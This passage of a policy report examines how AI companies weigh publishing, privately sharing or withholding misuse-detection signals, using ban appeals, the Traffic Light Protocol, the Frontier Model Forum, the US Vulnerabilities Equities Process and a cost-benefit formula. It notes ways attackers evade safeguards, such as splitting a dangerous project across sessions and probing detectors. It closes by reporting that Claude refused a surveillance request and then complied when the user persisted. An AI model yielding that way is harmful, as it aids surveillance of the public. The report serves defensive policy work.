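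Canada may soon require more through Bill C-34. The Canadian government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes a new regulator that would issue guidelines on when services should notify the national police. Chatbot services would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 Could Mean for Children Under 16 on Social Media*. The law firm BLG (2026) notes that social media companies would have to describe in their published safety plans how they notify the police. The bill has not passed, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that it was still before a parliamentary committee.

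### What a wrongly banned user needs to know

Customers whom a detection signal has wrongly flagged have the strongest claim to know about it. For example, a translation agency's 30 employees might pay for an AI service with company cards from the same bank, start their work with the same prompt, and connect through one office VPN. The AI company could mistake the agency for a reseller and ban all 30 accounts.

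If the AI company says only that the agency broke its terms, the agency doesn't know what to deny. If the company explains that it looks for 20 or more accounts with cards from one issuer and the same opening prompt, the agency can clear up the mistake in an afternoon. A real reseller given that explanation could change its accounts to avoid detection just as quickly, and could sell the information to others.

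#### Naming the rule

The company could name the rule without explaining how it detected the breach. If it told the agency "We believe you are reselling access," the agency could respond with employment records and a list of its clients. An actual reseller would learn little from the message, because it would already know it was reselling.

Naming the rule behind a ban works best when the user's own conversations are the evidence. A researcher banned for asking how to make a virus spread more easily can look up the question and explain it, and the company may not need to reveal that a classifier flagged it. The rule's name is less useful to someone banned because of who else shared their proxy, since that person may have no idea why the company suspects them.

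#### Showing evidence on appeal

A company could instead reveal more once a user appeals. But attackers with thousands of disposable accounts might appeal just to collect the explanations. If the company revealed the exact signal each time, a reseller could sacrifice 20 accounts and compare the explanations. The company could ask for proof of identity before showing any evidence, but this would deter some honest users, especially those who fear their governments.

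Often, the company would only need to share its conclusion, not its signal. It could tell the translation agency, "We believe these 30 accounts belong to one operation." The agency would agree and explain that the accounts belong to its staff, without needing to know that the company had linked them by their cards and prompts.

A freelancer who happened to share a proxy with a reseller would be in a worse position. If the company told her it had linked her account to the reseller's, she could only say that she had never heard of the reseller. She would have to disprove a connection without knowing what the company thought it was.

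#### Independent review

For cases like the freelancer's, the most promising solution is an independent reviewer who can see the signal in confidence. The reviewer could ask how many honest customers use the same proxy and whether anything else links her account to the reseller. The company would have to answer, but neither she nor an attacker pretending to be in her position would learn the threshold.

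The DSA already lets users of online platforms appeal to the company for free, and the company can't leave the decision entirely to automated systems. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding. These rights cover services that spread users' content to the public, so they may not help someone who lost access to a private chatbot. An outside body also can't test a secret signal properly if it sees only the company's summary of the evidence.

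OpenAI reviews its own decisions. Its *Transparency and content moderation* invites users to appeal by email and says OpenAI may consider new information. An appeal could work for the translation agency, which has documents to send, but the freelancer can add only her denial.

| Approach | Best suited to | What an attacker might gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the rule | Bans based on the user's own conversations | Very little | Doesn't explain links to strangers |
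| Showing the conclusion on appeal | Groups of accounts with an innocent explanation | Confirmation that the company linked the accounts | The user may have no way to disprove the link |
| Showing the exact signal on appeal | Errors that only the user can explain | A way to avoid the next ban | Attackers can appeal to collect signals |
| Confidential independent review | Mistaken links between accounts | Little, unless the reviewer leaks | Slow and expensive |

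A company could combine these options. It could name the rule in every ban notice, show its conclusion to people who appeal, and reserve independent review for people it has linked to someone else's misuse. Most bans would never reach the reviewer, so even a service that bans thousands of accounts a month might be able to manage this.

European judges have approved a similar arrangement for automated credit checks. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of her automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or a court, which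 would decide how much she could see.

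## Can signals be shared with some people and kept from attackers?

AI companies could share detection signals confidentially, much as a court can examine a secret credit-scoring formula without giving it to people who would use it to cheat. They already exchange some information about misuse privately. But every extra recipient could leak the signals, and a group small enough to keep them secret may leave out organisations that need them.

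### Who could use a signal

Between publishing a signal and telling nobody, a company has at least six kinds of recipient to consider.

| Recipient | What it could do with a signal | How the signal might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI companies | Find the same operators among their own customers | Staff pass it on, or a wave of bans gives it away |
| Affected platforms, such as app stores and banks | Look for linked apps, accounts or cards | Notices to the people they remove |
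| Victims | Usually little, since they can't see the accounts | Publicity or a lawsuit |
| Governments | Investigate the operators and demand records | Court evidence, or release under freedom of information laws |
| Vetted researchers | Measure errors and study how attackers adapt | Published papers or poorly secured computers |
| Auditors | Test the company's claims | An overly detailed report |

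Other AI companies have the most use for a signal because they see the same kinds of accounts, payments and prompts. Most other recipients need different information. A victim of the dating-app studio could use the names of its apps to dispute a payment, but could do little with the pattern that exposed the studio's accounts. Apple and Google needed the publishers' identities, which Anthropic gave them privately. Researchers can often work with a sample of banned accounts, and EU law gives some of them similar access by letting them request platforms' unpublished data.

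A recipient can also give a signal away just by using it. Suppose one AI company tells four others that a reseller pays with cards from a particular issuer. If all five ban the matching accounts in the same week, the reseller will notice that its accounts with other cards survived at every company, and can then guess the signal.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a signal within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six recipients and 64% with 50.

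### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to say how far a recipient may pass something on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them as follows:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people at a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
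- TLP:AMBER is for the same people and for the organisation's clients, again if they need to know.
- TLP:GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, but not for public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

Paine and colleagues reverse FIRST's definitions of the two amber levels, saying that AMBER limits sharing to the organisation and AMBER+STRICT extends it to the organisation's clients. FIRST's definitions are the ones to follow. A company that relied on the reversed definitions might mark a signal AMBER to keep it inside one organisation, and the recipient could then properly send it to clients.

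Even under the correct definitions, a signal can reach more people than the sender expects. FIRST defines clients as people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. Google's clients include Mandiant's customers, so a signal that Google received as AMBER could reach any of them that needed it. FIRST also lets "organization" mean all the members of a sharing group, so AMBER+STRICT could cover one company or every company in the group. A sender can avoid both problems by naming the permitted companies, since FIRST allows extra restrictions.

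The protocol depends on trust, and FIRST describes no penalty for breaking it. In slides from October 2022, the Brazilian incident response team CERT.br (2022) said FIRST's working group still had to address how to keep AMBER from becoming GREEN "in practice". The labels also restrict who may see a signal but not how recipients may use it. A company worried about simultaneous bans would have to add its own instruction, such as "investigate, but don't ban anyone on this basis before June".

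### Letting others use a detector without seeing it

A company can sometimes let others benefit from a signal without giving it to them. Leibowicz and colleagues set out five levels of exposure for tools that detect AI-generated video.

| Level | What outsiders get | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | A working copy | Attackers can test it privately and train against it |
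| Open access queries | Almost unlimited checks on their own videos | Attackers alter a fake until it passes |
| Public untrained model | The design without the trained weights | Well-equipped attackers can train their own copy |
| Controlled access service | Checks for approved users, perhaps with a limit | Someone steals or lends a login |
| Private use | Nothing, unless they belong to the organisation or coalition that runs it | Fewer people can improve it or benefit from it |

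An AI company may be exposing more about its detection signals than it thinks. Leibowicz and colleagues count fast action on individual items as open access, so a classifier that blocks prompts within seconds belongs near the top of the table, even if the company has never shown it to outsiders.

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", somewhere between publication and complete secrecy. If developers share detectors too little, fewer researchers work on detection and most defenders never get the latest methods. They suggest giving the strongest detectors to a few trusted organisations and offering weaker versions through civil society groups, with monitoring and limits on use. Those groups would vet journalists and others who wanted access. They would have a reason to be generous, but also to be careful, because they could lose their own access if they vetted people badly.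 Users could ask for a potentially very harmful video to be checked with a stronger detector.

An AI company could run its misuse detectors in a similar way. Another company would submit details of a suspicious account and get back a score, without learning the rule behind it. The detector's owner could limit the number of checks and cut off anyone who misused them. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* describes an invented case in which a government propagandist uses a reporter's stolen password to test fakes on Google's detector, and Google notices the spike in traffic and locks the account. Google could not have cut off access this way if the reporter had held a copy of the detector. But an AI company requesting a check would have to send a customer's details to a competitor.

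Restricting access also disadvantages people outside the group. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that journalists and civil society groups in poorer countries could have little access if nobody pays for local organisations to vet users and train them. They acknowledge that this might still be better than publishing detectors that soon stop working for everyone. Similarly, a small AI company in Nairobi might attract resellers that larger companies had banned but have no way to learn how to recognise them.

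### What AI companies have built

Banks, hospitals and organisations in other sectors have long shared warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership groups that collect and distribute threat information. The nearest equivalent for large AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined.

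The six companies have had a formal sharing agreement since March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects: flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. "Threats" can include suspected attackers and indicators. But the agreement focuses on major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced hacking. It would therefore probably cover a signal that exposed an espionage group but might not cover one that exposed romance scammers.

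About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). It gives no totals, and none of its examples is a feature of accounts or payments. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models.

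The companies have apparently used the Forum against distillation as well. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. This is the strongest sign that competitors may be exchanging detection signals, but "information" could also mean suspects' names or lists of addresses. Even a good signal would miss some copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that developers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop. The customers who had those conversations may have been genuine.

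The better-documented exchanges are about particular operators. OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders led Anthropic to the operation in Kenya, and Anthropic gave its partners indicators for GTG-1002. The public record shows that AI companies share tips, indicators and jailbreaks, but not whether they share thresholds, classifiers or the features that link accounts.

American officials and technology companies have started several other projects, most of them for different purposes:

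- In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published a playbook for sharing AI security information voluntarily.
- The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a dedicated AI-ISAC, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes no completion date.
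- In July 2026, the White House announced a group that brings together AI developers and essential services. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its subject as software vulnerabilities that AI systems find.
- In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026) began a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments, to help those governments use AI in their own defence.

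A proposal from August 2026 could go further. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes plans by an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Members would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI systems, and the exchange could publish detection rules where appropriate. No single company would control its findings. The proposal mainly covers AI systems that fail or exceed their permissions, rather than customers who misuse them. The exchange would also be a poor place to share a live detection signal. If each of 120 recipients had a 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 91%.

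### What happens to shared indicators

Security companies have exchanged indicators for much longer, and researchers have now traced some of those exchanges. Galloway, Chang and colleagues presented one such study, *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, in February 2026. They wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously enough to look like malware and submitted one to each of 30 security vendors. Whenever someone ran a program, it contacted a uniquely named web domain and left a copy of itself that carried a record of where it had been. The researchers could then see who ran each program, who passed it on and who only looked up the domain.

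About two-thirds of the vendors analysed the programs, but only 17% shared what they had extracted. Four vendors redistributed much of the material, so many others depended on them. Delays of hours or days along the way added as much as 20% to the time before someone blocked a domain or took it down. One antivirus company seemed to wait about two days before sharing with a major distributor. Belonging to a sharing network doesn't guarantee that a member will receive useful information in time.

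The study also shows how defenders can alert attackers without meaning to. Some of the domains received more than 100 lookups a day in the first week. If an attacker had owned these domains, they could have seen the lookups and realised that defenders were investigating. Galloway and colleagues warn that this kind of probing can also breach sharing agreements. An AI company that received a signal about a reseller could make the same mistake by visiting the reseller's website from its own office network.

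Attackers already collect information of this kind. Some malware carries a list of IP addresses that security companies use for analysis, and stops running if the machine it is on uses one of them. Galloway and colleagues searched 90 days of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and found 874 files containing three addresses they had seen in their experiment. The security companies had exposed the addresses by using them repeatedly.

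This evidence has limits for AI companies. The researchers mostly used services that accept files from the public, so their programs usually spread through intended sharing, not a breach of confidence. They didn't measure how often people leak material marked AMBER, but they suggest that companies could use the same technique to find out. An AI company could add a different unused domain to each partner's copy of a confidential list. If someone looked up the domain from one copy, the company would know which partner to ask. It would learn nothing if an attacker read the list and switched accounts without looking up the domain.

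### How a trusted body could check a claim

Governments face a similar problem when their spies discover that another country is breaking an agreement. They want others to believe them but don't want to reveal how they know. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that an international organisation can help if it is able to receive, protect and act on intelligence.

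Carnegie and Carson's main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A government can tell the agency about a suspected hidden facility, and the agency can ask to inspect it. If inspectors find undeclared nuclear material, the agency can report what they found without revealing the satellite or informant that led them there. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence after the agency improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other things changed in the same period, including the end of the Cold War, so better protection may not explain all of the fall.

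An AI company's claims are harder to check this way because most of the evidence is in its own records. An inspector can take a sample at a nuclear site, but checking the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would require access to Anthropic's logs and the right to choose which accounts to examine. The checker could pick 300 accounts at random, review the features that linked them to Alibaba, and see how many unrelated accounts had the same features. If it found no mistaken links among the 300, the true share of mistaken links would probably be below 1%. The checker could publish that result without revealing the features.

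Several organizations could take on this job, but none is ready. The EU's AI Office already receives confidential documents about the most capable models, but not the evidence behind threat reports. An accounting or security firm could do the work under contract, but the company that hired it could decline to rehire it. The Frontier Model Forum can handle confidential material, but its members would be judging one another, sometimes over accusations against competitors they share.

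A new industry body might eventually be better placed to check threat reports. OpenAI confirms in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that it is working on one with Anthropic and Google. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. Such a body could check threat reports credibly only if it chose its own samples and could publish results its founders disliked.

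Carnegie and Carson also find that governments with good intelligence gain influence over an international organisation because they choose which violations to report to it. Better security would not fix this weakness. An AI company could likewise show a checker strong cases against its competitors and withhold cases that its own safeguards missed, so the checker would have to examine some cases that the company had not selected.

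### Objections to private sharing

Competition law is the objection that companies raise most often. If rivals agree on which customers to refuse, they may break laws against collusion, even if they believe those customers are abusive. The risk is greater with distillation because the suspected customers are also rivals. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public might be able to obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum had made a similar request for clearer protections in May (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

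These are reasonable questions, but legal uncertainty can also be an excuse for sharing little. Companies can reduce the legal risk by exchanging evidence of abuse and letting each recipient decide how to respond. They don't need to discuss prices or agree on a common list of banned customers.

Privacy is a more serious problem for some signals than for others. A pattern such as "accounts that send the same opening prompt within a day" identifies nobody, but a list of card numbers and email addresses can identify people, some of whom may be innocent people whose cards were stolen. Two companies can compare such lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries they have in common. It works for exact items like card numbers but is much less useful for habits or writing patterns. It also doesn't protect a customer whose entry is on both lists by mistake.

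Such mistakes can spread from one company to the rest. Suppose five companies each wrongly flag 1% of honest customers. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five flag a given honest customer is one in ten billion. If four of them copy the first company's flags, the chance is one in 100. A freelancer whom one company wrongly linked to a reseller could then lose access to every major model, and each company might take the other bans as confirmation.

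Security companies already have this problem. Galloway and colleagues note that vendors often repeat one another's labels, which creates an illusion of consensus. AI companies could limit the damage by recording where each flag came from and requiring some evidence of their own before banning anyone. If the company that raised the flag reversed its decision, it would also have to tell everyone it had warned. None of these steps would require a company to reveal the signal to the customer.

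Customers and smaller competitors still cannot tell whether the companies take such precautions. The Forum's six members decide what to share and who may join, and they publish no figures on the results. Each year, they could publish how many signals they exchanged, how many accounts recipients banned because of them, and how many of those bans recipients later reversed. An attacker would learn very little from those numbers, especially if the Forum combined them for all six companies.

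## How can an AI company decide what to reveal, item by item?

An AI company drafting a threat report can publish each item, share it privately or keep it secret. A rough calculation will settle many of these choices, but it works badly for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, and the company may have its own reasons to prefer one answer.

### A simple model

Suppose a signal prevents v worth of harm each day the company uses it, after subtracting the harm to honest customers it wrongly flags. The unit could be $1,000 of fraud, as long as the company uses the same unit throughout. The signal works for S days if the company keeps it secret and P days if the company publishes it. If it is published, outsiders gain b for each day it still works, plus a one-off benefit, h, from finding past attacks and checking the company's claims.

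If the company keeps the signal secret, it gains v for each of S days. If it publishes, it gains v for only P days, so it gives up v(S − P). In return, outsiders gain b for each of P days, plus h. Publishing is the better choice when outsiders gain more than the company gives up:

bP + h > v(S − P)

The table applies this to a banned operator's domain and to a sign-up pattern that many fraudulent accounts share. All the numbers are invented.

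| | Publish the domain | Publish the sign-up pattern | Share the pattern with other AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily value to the company (v) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Life if secret (S) | 3 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| Life once published or shared (P) | 1 day | 14 days | 150 days |
| Daily value to recipients (b) | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| One-off benefit (h) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Recipients gain | 15 | 19 | 1,200 |
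| Company gives up | 2 | 1,660 | 300 |
| Decision | Publish | Don't publish | Share |

After the ban, the domain is much more useful to other defenders than to the company. Bouwman and colleagues found that most of the indicators they could trace had been abandoned before the reports came out. Even if the operator had abandoned this domain by then too, outsiders would still gain 10 from searching old records, and the company would lose nothing.

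The sign-up pattern is the opposite case. Keeping it secret would help the company find new fraudulent accounts for six months. Publishing it would help outsiders little in the two weeks before fraudsters adapted, because most of them never see anyone sign up for an AI service. Other AI companies do see sign-ups, so the daily benefit is much higher when the company shares the pattern with them.

Sharing is still better than secrecy only if the recipients are careful. The company and its peers together gain 18 a day from the pattern, so they need 100 days to match the 1,800 the company would have gained by keeping it secret. If a peer leaked the pattern after 60 days, the total would be only 1,080, less than if the company had told nobody.

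### How accurate the estimates need to be

A company can't measure most of these quantities in advance, but rough estimates are often enough. Publishing the domain would still be right if the company's loss were seven times its estimate. Publishing the sign-up pattern would make sense only if outsiders gained at least 87 times as much as estimated. Staff can decide such items quickly and spend their time on those where the gain and loss are close.

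A company may also care less about outsiders than about its own customers. It should still publish the domain even if it valued a benefit to outsiders at only a seventh of the same benefit to itself. But it would share the sign-up pattern only if it valued a benefit to its competitors at more than a quarter of the same benefit to itself. Private sharing therefore depends more on the company's goodwill than publishing old domains does.

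When the decision is close, a company should lean toward withholding a signal, because it can still publish it later but can't undo publication. Someone should also read the complete draft as an attacker would before it is published, since details that seem harmless separately may reveal a signal together. For example, a reseller could compare the name of a proxy supplier, the date of a wave of bans and the number of accounts with its own records, and work out which accounts the company had linked.

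### When the answer changes

Attackers who probe a service may discover a signal without any help from a report. If they would work out the sign-up pattern within 15 days anyway, the company would lose only one day of use by publishing it, worth 10. Outsiders would still gain 19, so the company should publish. With the other numbers unchanged, publishing is the better choice whenever the pattern would otherwise stay secret for less than about 16 days.

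Such rapid probing is plausible for a group like GTG-20006, which had automated its malware testing. But a company shouldn't assume that every reseller probes that quickly, or it will publish signals that would have worked for months if kept secret.

A replacement signal lowers v instead, because once it is running, the old signal is worth only what it catches that the replacement misses. If that falls from 10 a day to 0.1, the company loses 16.6 by publishing the old signal and outsiders gain 19. If the old signal still adds 1 a day, the company loses 166, which is far too much.

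A tested replacement therefore isn't enough on its own to justify publishing the old signal. In the earlier example of a company that replaced its signal for finding resellers, the old signal caught 800 accounts in every 1,000, and the replacement missed 100 of those. So v would fall from 10 to 1.25, and the loss from publishing would be about 208. The company should then publish only if the one-off benefit were at least 194, rather than 5. The benefit could be that large if the old signal had led to many mistaken bans and the customers needed the details to appeal.

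A signal's age can also change whether the company should reveal it. If the sign-up pattern will last 180 days and the company has used it for 165, only 15 days remain, and the calculation is the same as in the probing example. The company won't know in advance exactly when the pattern will stop working, but it can watch for a fall in the share of newly discovered fraudulent accounts that match it. The company therefore has good reason to reconsider every secret signal on a fixed date, even if nothing seems to have happened.

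### Thresholds for biological misuse

The calculation is a poor guide to whether a company should publish the score at which it blocks a biology request. Publishing the score would usually do no harm, but very rarely doing so might help someone get through a safeguard and cause enormous harm, and nobody can estimate that chance well.

Suppose outsiders would gain 50 units of benefit from knowing the threshold, and a catastrophe would do 10 million units of harm. If publication raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, the average harm would be 10 units and the company should publish, but at one in 10,000 the average harm would be 1,000 units and it should not. The company has no data it could use to tell these two cases apart. Even at one in 10,000, it could publish 100 such thresholds and have a 99% chance of causing no catastrophe, so a clean record would be very weak evidence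 that the risk is lower.

AI companies are also unsure how much their models could contribute to such a catastrophe. Anthropic says tests showed that its models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology. It says it can't give the same assurance about its current models, and it has put stronger restrictions on them as a precaution.

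For safeguards against mass harm, a fixed rule is safer than weighing each detail's expected benefit against its expected loss. The company should withhold any detail that would make such a safeguard noticeably easier to get past, even if the expected benefit looks larger. One objection is that a company could use this rule to avoid all scrutiny of its biology safeguards. It can answer much of that objection by publishing tested error rates.

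For example, independent biologists could write 1,000 dangerous requests and 10,000 ordinary ones. If the safeguards blocked 985 of the dangerous requests and 300 of the ordinary ones, the company could report that they missed 1.5% of the first group and wrongly blocked 3% of the second. Scientists could see how much legitimate work the safeguards obstruct, and governments could ask whether 1.5% is low enough. They could do neither with a bare threshold, such as a score of 0.8, unless they also knew how the classifier assigned its scores.

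Error rates would show an attacker that some dangerous requests get through, but not which ones. The company should report one combined rate, because separate rates would reveal its weakest safeguard. It should keep the test requests private, because they are dangerous to publish and would be useless for the next test if developers could train on them.

The tests must include people who are trying to get around the safeguards, for instance by splitting a project across sessions as the rocket developers in Yemen did. A classifier might block 98.5% of openly dangerous requests and still let through most of a project split up this way. The company should therefore report how often testers completed a whole dangerous task, as well as how often a single request succeeded.

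### How the US government decides which flaws to disclose

The US government has a formal procedure for a similar choice. When an agency finds a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, it can report the flaw so the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it for hacking. Agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), created in 2010. "Equities" means the agencies' competing interests.

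Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the process set out in the original charter. The review board includes the CIA, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Some members mainly want to use flaws, while others mainly want to fix them.

The agency that found a flaw submits a description and a recommendation. A secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. The submitting agency can bring in experts to support its position. If the members can't agree, they vote.

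If the board decides to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it withholds, it reconsiders every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or is fixed some other way. When the government learns that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting a secret flaw, the board has one business day to decide again. The board can also choose something between disclosing and withholding, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

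The board weighs the danger to critical infrastructure and the public against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military. A revised charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, and puts the National Security Council in charge of the process. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the government released the charter amid concern about its hoard of secret flaws, after losing control of hacking tools that others then used in large attacks. A company that keeps secret signals on file runs a similar risk, so its estimate of S should allow for leaks.

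The U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. The public is entitled to an appendix with the number disclosed and the number known to have been fixed. Intelligence agencies must also tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit.

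### What critics say about the process

Few figures are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year, including ten flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. It does not give the number withheld, and it describes the number fixed as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

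Officials had previously claimed that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was also true in 2023, when they disclosed 39, the board would have withheld about four at most. That estimate excludes flaws that never reached the board, because agencies don't have to submit those they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under certain agreements. They must, however, tell the board how many they leave out.

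An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public also doesn't know how often the agencies that hack outvote those that defend. Civil liberties groups had objected earlier that only government agencies took part in decisions and that nobody seemed to represent the public. The 2017 charter formally gives priority to the public's interest but doesn't give the public a vote.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and was a security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the risks reliably. A software maker may know how many direct customers use a faulty piece of code, but not how many other companies have built it into medical devices or cash machines. If the makers struggle to estimate the danger, she argues, the government will too. An AI company would likewise struggle to estimate b in the formula above, because it can't see how many outsiders would use a published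 signal.

A written procedure also does nothing if people ignore it. Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it knew about, and it did so without involving the other agencies. The process is still policy, not law, except for its reporting requirements. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that an administration could reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

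The number of decisions may soon be a problem as well. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that AI will uncover so many flaws that the government has to change the process. An AI company with hundreds of items in a threat report has the same problem, and needs a way to settle most of them without a meeting.

### A procedure for an AI company

AI companies already make comparable decisions about software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could secure their software. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes the project as an attempt at a private version of the VEP. Ben Buchanan, one of the episode's two guests, advises Anthropic. Detection signals need their own procedure, however, because the VEP defaults to disclosure, and withholding a working signal can protect the public.

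The default should therefore depend on the item. The company should normally publish traces that it no longer uses, such as a banned operator's domains. It should normally keep a working signal from the public but consider sharing it with other AI companies. Anyone who wants to depart from the default would have to give a reason. The rest of the procedure could work as follows:

1. The investigator lists every item in the draft that could help someone find misuse or avoid detection.
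2. The investigator gives a rough range for each quantity in the formula and recommends publishing, sharing or withholding.
3. The team that built the detector, the staff who handle appeals and someone who works with outside defenders have five working days to object.
4. A reviewer from outside the detector team decides the disputed items and checks a random sample of the others.
5. The company records each decision, the reason for it, the estimates behind it and a date for reconsideration.
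6. The reviewer looks at each withheld item again on that date, or sooner if the signal leaks, a replacement is ready or the number of matches falls sharply.

The staff who handle appeals belong in the third step because they see customers a signal has wrongly flagged. Otherwise, the discussion would probably be between people who want to catch more fraudsters and people who want to publish more about them.

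The record doesn't have to be long. An invented example might look like this:

| Item | Decision | Reason | Reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's domain | Publish | The account is banned, and victims can search their records | Not needed |
| Sign-up pattern | Share with four AI companies | It still finds other fraudsters, and there is no tested replacement | In three months, or if matches fall by half |
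| Threshold for blocking biology requests | Withhold, but publish error rates | It could help someone get past a safeguard against mass harm | When the company retrains the classifier |
| Clue from another company | Withhold | The other company asked for confidentiality | In three months, after asking again |

The last row deals with a weakness of the VEP. A promise of confidentiality can justify withholding an item, but the company should still record it. Otherwise, a company could avoid review by getting its most useful signals from partners.

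The company should also find out what happened after each decision. The intelligence agencies failed to do this when they didn't count the flaws that makers had fixed. The company could ask a few banks and platforms whether they used the published domains, and compare how long each signal worked with how long it was expected to work. If the detector team keeps predicting 180 days for signals that fail after 40, the reviewer should stop accepting its estimates.

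### The company's conflict of interest

Those checks matter because the company chooses the numbers. If a team wanted to keep the domain secret, it could claim that the domain was worth 10 a day and would last 30 days, and the calculated loss from publishing it would rise from 2 to 290. The team might believe its own claim, because people who have spent months building a detector tend to overestimate how well it works and how long it will last.

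Secrecy can also hide a detector that hardly works. Suppose a signal catches only 3% of fraudulent accounts. The company could truthfully say that publishing it would help fraudsters, and readers would probably assume it catches far more. Before agreeing to withhold a signal, the reviewer should ask how many abusive accounts it has caught that nothing else caught. If there are very few, v is small and the argument for secrecy is weak.

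Outsiders have found such a weakness in a related business. Bouwman and colleagues detected one threat intelligence seller's 30-day delay in publishing indicators because they could compare its feed with independent network records. They sent a draft of their findings to both companies they had studied, but the only one that replied didn't answer their questions about its internal processes. The researchers had agreed not to name either company, so the slow seller's customers may still not know about the delay.

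Publishing can serve a company's interests too. A threat report shows customers and politicians that the company is watching for misuse, and a dramatic case attracts more attention than a routine one. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic writes that it knows of no private company that had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The cases may well be important, but the claim also promotes Anthropic.

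The same report says that Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its more advanced models, and mentions the safeguards that limit harmful hacking. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or Anthropic may have missed the ones who used Fable and Mythos. Readers would need to know how often Anthropic fails to detect misuse on each model before they could treat the absence of cases as evidence of safety.

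Anthropic publishes some facts that make its work look less effective. One customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledges that the system is still running, because the agency operates it on its own machines with other AI models. In one of its Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic reports that Claude refused a request, then complied when the user kept asking.

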